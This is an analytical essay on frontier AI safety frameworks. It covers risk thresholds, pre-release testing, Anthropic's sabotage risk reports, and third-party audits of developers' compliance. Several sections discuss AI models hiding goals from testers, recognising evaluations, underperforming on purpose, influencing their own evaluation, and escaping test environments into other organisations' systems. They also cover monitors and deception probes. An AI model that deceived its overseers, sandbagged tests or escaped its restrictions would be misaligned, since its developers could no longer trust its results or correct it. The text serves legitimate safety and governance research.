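Unclear wording can also let a company decide that its model has not crossed a threshold. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anterola and colleagues report that in April, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic accepted that many models already gave such help if the threshold was read literally. It said the literal reading didn't match the risk the policy was about, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

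The new test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is a better threshold because the need for such specialists is what keeps these weapons rare. But for some weeks, Anthropic's published threshold had a literal meaning that the company said it did not intend, and no outsider had the power to hold the company to the text.

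The main case for numbers is that predictions with words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance gives outsiders a reference point for spotting any weakening. This matters most for a document that binds its author under SB 53, because without numbers an attorney general would have to show that some help was "meaningful" or some harm "severe", arguing against the experts who chose the word. OpenAI says its threshold decisions reflect "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it's hard to see how anyone could prove such a judgement wrong except by showing bad faith.

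A framework can use both a fixed number and judgement. Harbeck could write that a doubling of scores always counts as crossing the threshold, and that its risk staff may also declare it crossed on any other evidence. The number would set a minimum that an outsider can check, and judgement could only make the rule stricter. Harbeck would still have to replace the test when it went out of date, but it would have to do so openly.

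### DeepMind's missing "2x"

In February 2025, version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework included a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The company would consider it crossed if progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 that September, the phrase became "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and version 3.1 keeps that wording. Google DeepMind (2025) said when announcing version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu, who compared the two texts, found that companies repeatedly drop numbers from their thresholds when they revise their frameworks.

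DeepMind removed both the multiple and the years used for comparison. An example with round figures from a footnote in Anthropic's policy shows the effect. Suppose that from 2020 to 2024 the effective computing power behind the best models, counting both more hardware and better algorithms, grew ninefold a year. Doubling that speed means making two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

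Growth of 27-fold would be one and a half times the old speed. Under the 2025 wording, an outsider could say that 27-fold growth fell short of DeepMind's example and 81-fold growth met it. Under the current wording, either might count as "substantial".

Losing the dates matters as much. If progress ran at 27-fold a year in 2025 and 2026, those years now count toward the historical rate too. A jump to 81-fold in 2027 would be twice the speed of 2020–2024 but only a third faster than the previous two years, so the company could call it gradual.

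The old number was weaker than it looked, because "e.g." marked it as only an example and people disagree about how to measure AI progress. Anthropic's experience shows how hard progress is to measure. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the company's research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it adopted a threshold based on two years of progress in a single year.

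Readers then asked whether this meant doubling the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. The number was definite enough for readers to notice the ambiguity and for Anthropic to have to answer them.

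DeepMind's wording may also have legal weight. The GovAI post notes that DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't appear to have a separate compliance document, which would make this framework the text that California can enforce against Google. Under the earlier wording, which included "2x" and "2020–2024", an attorney general could have asked Google for two growth rates and compared them. Under the current wording, the two sides would first have to argue about which years count as historical and how much faster counts as substantial.

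## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

Whether a company writes its thresholds in words or numbers, someone has to decide whether a new model crosses them. Developers do this in much the same order, running cheap tests first, then expensive ones, and then making a judgement.

### From cheap tests to a decision

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that it can repeat on every model its Frontier Governance Framework covers. Each test is a proxy for a dangerous ability that OpenAI can't measure directly, and the company decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have reached a new risk tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, since a model can do well on virology questions and still be little use to someone in a laboratory.

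A high score therefore leads to slower evaluation. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. OpenAI also consults outside experts and uses third-party tests that take more time and money. Its staff then weigh this evidence, check how well the safeguards work, and compare the remaining risk with the level the company accepts. If the risk is too high, OpenAI adds safeguards or doesn't deploy the model. If it is acceptable, the company records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

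At Anthropic, the people who test a model don't decide whether to release it. Three specialist teams tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and reported on what it could do, and an internal Alignment Stress Testing team criticised their report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then made the decision, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The teams tested several snapshots, copies saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions without safety training, because a model that refuses a question doesn't reveal whether it knows the answer. Anthropic counted the highest score any snapshot achieved.

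### Why a test score is a lower bound

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. The result depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so a tester who used only the standard scaffold would have missed more than half of the speed-up the model could achieve.

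Users will keep improving scaffolds and prompts after release, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers' mistakes can also lead them to underestimate a model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Companies allow for this with a safety margin, the gap between the result that makes them act and the result they fear. Harbeck, the invented developer, fears a model that doubles people's scores on its planning test, and it acts when a model raises them to 1.5 times what they were. That margin is enough if the model's true effect is up to a third larger than the test shows.

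The gap between Anthropic's two scaffolds was much larger, at about 2.25 times (427 ÷ 190). The two tests use different scales, so this figure doesn't transfer directly. But if Harbeck wanted to allow for a gap of that size, it would have to act at a score of 0.89 (2 ÷ 2.25). Every model would exceed that score, because a model that gives no help at all scores 1. A margin therefore works only when testers come reasonably close to a model's full ability.

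Anthropic's first policy called for a margin of sixfold scaling between tests and the danger level. In 2024 the company said its techniques couldn't confidently predict such a buffer, and that it was relying on observation and rough predictions instead. A simpler rule has replaced such calculations, under which a company treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out. OpenAI says it has done this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

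### Claude Opus 4: protection without proof

Anthropic made the best-known decision of this kind in May 2025. At the time, its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger barriers to misuse and stronger security for the model's weights. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic science training make weapons of mass destruction.

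Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied them because it couldn't rule out the need for them, and that it reserved the right to remove them if further study showed they weren't required. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and kept it at ASL-2.

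Anthropic's main protections are classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring to look for attacks that got past the classifiers, and pays people who report such attacks through a bug bounty. It aims to strengthen the classifiers against a new attack within days to weeks.

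The framework helped mainly by setting out the ASL-3 requirements in writing before any model needed them. Anthropic was already building the protections in October 2024. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply them to its next, most advanced model even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. Staff still had to judge whether each new model needed the protections, and they concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't but that they couldn't tell for Opus 4.

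This precaution was also fairly easy to take. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, but Anthropic could still sell the model. A rule to act whenever a risk can't be ruled out is much harder to follow when the required action is to keep a finished model off the market.

### Claude Opus 4.6: sixteen people and a survey

By February 2026, Anthropic had trouble ruling out that a model had reached a different threshold in its policy at the time, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built tests that it expected any model with this ability to pass, so that failing them would show a model was below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

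| Test | Level Anthropic set | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up machine-learning code | 100-fold (300-fold is about 40 hours of expert work) | 427-fold at best |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Carry out small research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex checks | 66% |
| Fix difficult software bugs (a test for a lower threshold) | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

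A test that most models pass is saturated and can't distinguish a model just above the pass mark from one far above it. Anthropic said it would probably drop these tests, and it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on tools and scaffolding.

Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 said it was likely or already possible.

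This is weak evidence for a decision of this size. Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who said no, although some of them could also have misread the question. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said no the first time, about one in six of the technical staff could still have believed the opposite (if 17% did, a sample of 16 would all say no about 5% of the time). The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out how much of Anthropic's case depended on this survey.

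The respondents gave concrete reasons, saying that the model struggled to manage a week of loosely defined work, revise its plans when it learned something new, and keep track of a large body of code. These are plausible gaps that short tests would miss. Anthropic called this the most tenuous case it had made for ruling out a threshold, and placed the model in a "gray zone". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought the process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers about the next generation of models.

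### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had prepared for this uncertainty. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was more capable. A model past the research threshold would have required this kind of argument, along with ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold's requirements without deciding whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

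Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems uses that access, on its own, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 considers eight routes, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and influencing decisions inside a government. The report is a safety case in all but name, and it makes four claims:

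- Models that Anthropic trains by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, and no warning signs had appeared.
- Tests, interpretability work (studying a model's internal workings) and monitoring of early use found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those checks.
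- The model is too limited at secret reasoning and long, complex plans to do ambitious harm while Anthropic's monitoring and security are in place.

Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It acknowledges that its argument is weaker for a model that behaves badly only in certain situations, because catching such a model depends on whether testers tried the right situations.

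The report's main advantage over the survey is its structure, which lets a critic challenge one claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it. Some of the evidence deserves that scrutiny. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score each training task on the risk that it rewarded seeking power, and no task scored above 18 out of 100. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad goals could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it found no sign of this.

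The public version leaves out some sensitive text. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. But the report appeared on 10 February, shortly after the launch, so people could use the model before they could read the argument for its safety.

### Two hacking decisions in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic published a system card for without making it generally available. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, to find and fix such flaws.

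A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for hacking, so it played no part in Anthropic's most cautious release decision of the year. Under the policy, the company had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

The rules did shape the biology tests, and the outcome of one depended on where Anthropic set the threshold. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked it for 18 errors, any one of which would make the work fail. In earlier rounds, Anthropic would have treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important sign of growing ability. By February it had lowered that threshold to 1.8, after consulting experts. In April, people working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, which would have met the earlier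 threshold but not the new one.

The new threshold is defensible because a protocol with four fatal errors still fails. But the old threshold was an early warning, and Anthropic removed it about two months before publishing a result that would have triggered it.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.5 in the same month did follow a written rule. GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking than the other model, but OpenAI rated it "High" under its Preparedness Framework and so added safeguards.

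OpenAI's framework supplied the category and the reason to act, but staff decided which safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic's staff decided everything and chose the stricter outcome. An outsider who knew the test results could have roughly predicted OpenAI's response, but nobody could have predicted Anthropic's from its policy. Nothing in that policy would have stopped the company from reversing its decision a week later.

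### Claude Fable 5: one model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. The company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Anthropic trained one model and offered it in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, went to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights but adds classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities, and building rival frontier models. When a classifier flags a request in the consumer apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, and that breaking the hacking safeguards is extremely difficult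 but not impossible. Anthropic chose to block too much rather than too little so that it could launch sooner.

Biological risk was harder to judge. In one exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist who had a doctorate and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

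Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is whether a model can stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist. The exercise suggests that a model sometimes can, at least for a protective task in plant biology with a few participants. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold because it was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

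The threshold was two weeks old, and Mythos 5 would have crossed it under a literal reading of the previous wording. Anthropic had signalled the change in April, so it didn't invent the change for this model. It added the biology classifiers even though it had found the model to be below the threshold. Adding them made that finding less important, and is probably the best defence of the decision.

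The framework contributed most through disclosure. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. Anthropic therefore disclosed that a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model. It released the model partly because it didn't think such states were trying to do this, and didn't think the risk was greater than for other models already on the market. Its policy had no rule for deciding, based on these judgements, whether to release the model.

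Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two versions of one model, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable line to make abilities at this level more widely available.

### The objection to relying on behaviour

These decisions all depend heavily on how models behaved in tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such evidence can't support some of the claims that laws and frameworks now expect.

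They accept that testing works for many purposes, such as showing that a model has a dangerous ability or putting limits on bias. But it can't rule out that a model has a hidden goal or is deceiving its testers, because a model that hides a goal during the test behaves exactly like one without that goal. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered can't support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true.

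Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the model passes every test. If a model with such a goal would always hide it, the chance is still 5%. If the tests would catch such a model half the time, the chance falls to about 2.6% (0.025 ÷ 0.975). If they would catch it 99 times in 100, it falls to about 0.05%. How much the chance falls depends on how well such a model could hide its goal, and the pass itself gives no information about that.

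Newer models make this worse because they can often tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, and the model didn't always mention it in its written reasoning, so testers can't rule out this awareness by reading that reasoning. Anthropic has responded by finding the internal signals that go with a model's sense of being tested, suppressing them, and rerunning its tests. This is useful, but it depends on having found the right signals.

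Saturated tests are a problem even when the model isn't deceiving its testers. A test can show that a model has an ability, but to classify a model as below a threshold, a company has to show that the model lacks it. Once the model passes the tests meant to rule the ability out, the company has to rely on opinions, as Anthropic did with 16 of its staff.

Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing about what the law requires. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents but checked only four against the original text. They rank California's SB 53 among the worst mismatches between what a rule presumes and what outsiders can check. But SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden goals. The mismatch is greater for the companies' own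 claims, such as Anthropic's that Opus 4.6 very probably has no dangerous goals.

### Margins, monitoring and safety cases

Safety margins help when testers underestimate a model because they haven't yet found the best scaffold, but not when the model deliberately underperforms, since its score could then be any amount below its true ability.

Monitoring after release gives companies evidence from real use, on a scale no test can match. It suits failures that start small and that engineers can fix within weeks, such as a new way past a filter. It can't recover stolen weights or undo a disaster. Anthropic also accepts that a model could in principle behave well for months after release to avoid getting caught, but thinks current models are very unlikely to do this without earlier failures that would have revealed it.

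Seth and Sankarapu want companies to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. In research they cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive but far from proof. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe checking a million answers would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Someone would have to check every flagged answer, and the probe might miss kinds of deception that its makers hadn't studied.

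They concede that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap alone. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside checker repeats the company's probe and two related tests on a sealed computer, using pass marks the company can't lower, and publishes the result, pass or fail. They think the simpler parts could work today on models with up to about 70 billion weights, but not yet on the largest. The pilot seems worth trying, because even a failed attempt would show how far such evidence can be trusted.

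The strongest reply is the safety case, because it doesn't rely on behaviour tests alone. The third claim in Anthropic's sabotage report directly addresses the 5% problem, because if the model is a poor liar, its test results are informative. The fourth claim, if true, means the harm would be limited even if the first three were wrong. Other researchers go further. They assume the model is hostile and argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop it anyway. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this bounds the risk only while the restrictions hold, and doesn't reveal what the model is like. For a company deciding on a release, the bound on risk is probably more useful. But restrictions do fail, as they did in the four cases this year when Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

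They also doubt the usual comparison with aviation, where safety cases are routine, because physics limits how an aircraft can fail and engineers know most of the ways it does. A safety argument about a language model goes out of date much sooner than one about an aircraft. Anthropic warned that its first claim about Opus 4.6 held only because a similar and not much weaker model had already been in wide use. On 24 February, two weeks after publishing the report, it gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Until April, the public argument covered a weaker model than the one staff were using. Anthropic then published a new assessment, which put the risk at very low but higher than before.

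## Auditing a framework

For most decisions about the Claude models, Anthropic's own staff chose the tests, set the pass marks and judged the results. A few outsiders checked work of this kind in 2025 and 2026. But "audit" can refer to at least four kinds of check, and a company can pass one and fail the rest.

### Four checks that people call an audit

| Check | What the checker measures against | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
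|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has policies, owners, records and reviews for its AI work, within a stated scope | That any model is safe, or that the company's limits are sensible |
| Outside testing of a model | The tester's own tasks | The model can do at least what it did in the test | That it can't do more, or that the company acted on the result |
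| Compliance review | The company's own framework | Whether the company did what it wrote | Whether it wrote the right things |
| Adequacy review | The reviewer's view of what would keep the risk acceptable | Weak points in the framework, or in the argument that a model is safe | Anything firmer than an informed judgement |

A certifier auditing Harbeck AI, the invented developer, would find that the biology filter has an owner and an entry in the risk register. An outside tester would rerun the planning study and might get a score near 1.8. A compliance reviewer would confirm that Harbeck held the release until the filter blocked 99% of attempts. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether 99% is enough when an attacker can try a hundred times.

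In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The new standard covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors must have, how to calculate the length of an audit, and later surveillance and re-certification. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the competence rules are needed because this is a "new certification market". Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the new standard could not have applied to the original audit.

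Outside testing of models is more familiar than auditing of frameworks. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Most outside testers of frontier models get only the access ordinary users have, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and early access has rarely started more than a few weeks before launch.

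Compliance and adequacy are the easiest pair to confuse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them and covers only compliance. A company that fully complies with an undemanding framework may run more risk than one that breaks a small promise in a demanding framework.

### A compliance review, from scope to publication

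Suppose Harbeck commissions a compliance review for 2027, the year before the Illinois audit duty begins. It has to decide which version of the framework, which models and which months the review will cover. The review should include models that only Harbeck's staff use, because the framework covers internal use.

Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so a review at a fixed time each year may find them performing better than usual. A review tied to each big release would prompt that improvement when it helps most, but it might delay the release, and companies will resist that. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months, even in the most thorough version they describe.

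Harbeck then needs a reviewer. The large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and handle secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Security firms are good with sensitive systems, and law firms are good at interviews. Boutique AI auditors understand company policies on AI but mostly work with businesses that use models rather than build them. Homewood and colleagues favour an accounting firm that brings in an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor. That seems sensible, provided one firm signs the result, because several firms with no lead can blame each other for what they missed.

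The reviewer can't check a promise until someone has turned it into something observable. It could simply grade each commitment as it stands, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The better method is a control framework, which lists the concrete measures that would keep each promise. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a safety case stays accurate after release. The controls include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of the threats, and a meeting after each release. (They also describe a scale that grades how mature each process is, but think it goes beyond what a compliance review needs.)

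For Harbeck's filter, the controls might require that the running filter be the version the experts tested, that its owner approve every change, and that staff repeat the attack tests whenever a new bypass method appears. Harbeck or a firm it hires would write this list before the review starts. The reviewer should first compare the list with the framework, since a company could leave out a promise that is hard to keep.

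A reviewer can have four layers of access to a company. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to run itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether it set up the procedures. Interviews, message threads and walkthroughs show what staff do day to day. System logs and tests of the model show what the technology does. A reviewer who sees only the charts and minutes can't tell whether an engineer skipped a step.

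Companies have a fair reason to limit what reviewers can see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Harbeck can reduce the risk by letting reviewers read the most sensitive files only in a supervised room and by logging every file they open.

The reviewer checks a sample of the evidence. Suppose engineers changed the filter 50 times in 2027 and the reviewer checks ten changes at random. If one change lacked approval, the reviewer has a 20% chance of seeing it. If five did, the chance of seeing at least one is about 69%. Because sampling is much better at finding repeated lapses than single ones, the reviewer should also compare the filter now running with the tested version, which would show whether a different version is still in use.

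Staff may withhold information from the reviewer because they fear retaliation or hold shares that will be worth more if the model ships on time. Private interviews and anonymous reporting help, as does a clear statement from management that confidentiality agreements don't stop anyone from answering the reviewer.

For each control, the reviewer can find that Harbeck complied, partly complied or failed to comply, or can report that they couldn't tell. Harbeck should decide before the review which failures would delay a release. Homewood and colleagues set out three options: delay nothing, delay until the company complies in a few key areas, or delay until it complies everywhere. The second is the most realistic, but only if Harbeck names the key areas in advance, because a company that picks them after reading the findings will tend to pick the ones it has already fixed.

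Harbeck could disclose nothing about the review, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the fixes it plans. It could also give regulators and large customers more detail than it gives the public. Nuclear operators keep the results of their industry's peer reviews confidential, though a plant may say that one happened. If Harbeck publishes a summary, the reviewer should write it, because readers will suspect a company that writes its own of leaving out the bad parts.

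Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. In the lightest, an accounting firm reads organization charts and meeting minutes and grades the framework as written, and the company announces that a review took place. They think a frontier company could manage this for its first review. They may be right, but the public would learn almost nothing from it, yet the company could truthfully advertise that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance.

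### Anthropic's lapses of 2024, seen by an auditor

In October 2024 Anthropic published its own review of how well it had followed the first version of its policy. The review is unusually useful for working out what an outside auditor would do.

Anthropic judged that each lapse it found posed minimal risk. METR later graded problems in Anthropic's reports as minor, significant (raising real doubt about a claim, though the conclusion still holds) or critical (serious enough to reject the conclusion). On that scale, the late tests look minor and the other two lapses in the table look at least significant.

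| Lapse | Criterion | Evidence | Seriousness | What an outside auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished three days late | A round of tests every three months | The company's own account | Minor | Dated logs of both rounds, and a record of what staff did with the model in between |
| Some tests left out basic techniques | Tests should bring out what the model can really do | An internal report that listed the gaps | Significant | Test code, prompts, and access to the model to rerun a sample |
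| Tests in one domain not designed to show the sixfold buffer | Room for sixfold scaling between a passed test and the danger level | Observations and rough predictions by staff | Significant, perhaps critical | Scores of earlier, smaller models, the forecasts staff made from them, and later results to check the forecasts |

Anyone with the logs could quickly confirm that the tests were three days late. Anthropic said the delay let its teams improve the tests, which is plausible. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Under the new rule, the same tests would have been almost three months early. A compliance reviewer would have recorded a breach one year and none the next, but could not have said which interval was right, because a compliance review checks whether a company followed its rule, not whether the rule is adequate.

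The missing techniques can change whether a model appears safe. One of them was to take the best of several attempts. A model that solves a task on 10% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. If the danger threshold were 50%, the model would appear safe when judged on single attempts but not on the best of ten. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. An auditor with access could have tested that belief by rerunning a sample of the tasks.

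No auditor could have settled the buffer question, because Anthropic had promised something it didn't know how to do. The right finding would be that the company had not complied and that nobody could tell how much this mattered.

Anthropic also reported that it had replaced the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. An auditor might have spent longer arguing about that passage than about the three-day delay. The company found all of these lapses itself. An outside reviewer would start from the full list of promises and look for any that the company's account leaves out.

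Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that brief would catch a late test, but it is much less clear whether they would rerun the tests with better prompts.

### What outsiders found in Anthropic's risk reports

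METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly assessed adequacy. METR examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, rather than whether the company followed its policy.

The earliest is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts of the report with and without redactions, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which ordinary readers could not have judged.

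In March 2026, METR (2026) did the same for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about the alignment tests, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

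METR's next review was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher at 1% would tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. Staff also read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out.

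METR also found a counting error. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but only 15 had answered "unlikely", and one had never directly answered the question. METR could find this only after Anthropic shared details of its follow-up conversations, and METR expected the company to correct the report. The error is small, but it is the kind an audit should catch, and readers of the public version could not have found it.

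The review was slow, however. METR began its official review on 6 March, about a month after Opus 4.6 came out, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for more than two months, and METR states that its findings don't apply to that model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication and to make redactions. It did neither, but METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

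Later in 2026 Anthropic found a larger problem in the same February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, partly because most of the contractors' conversations were short, but it said that other problems like this, which it didn't know about, were now more likely.

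METR had not reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it can hardly be blamed for missing this. But a reviewer who starts from a company's report mostly checks what the company thought to include. To find a forgotten platform, someone has to ask for a list of every place the model runs.

Other companies have also allowed outside review. Outside experts criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

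Almost all of this is still voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has redactions that would stop a reader from judging the conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any report. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which says it should next time.

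### How much confidence an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thoroughly outsiders have reviewed a company. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the last two depend on heavy investment.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they would miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
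| AAL-2 | Months; part of the model's inner workings, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, broken procedures in the areas they sample | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
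| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several audit teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Very little, if it works as planned | Perhaps late 2027 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones.

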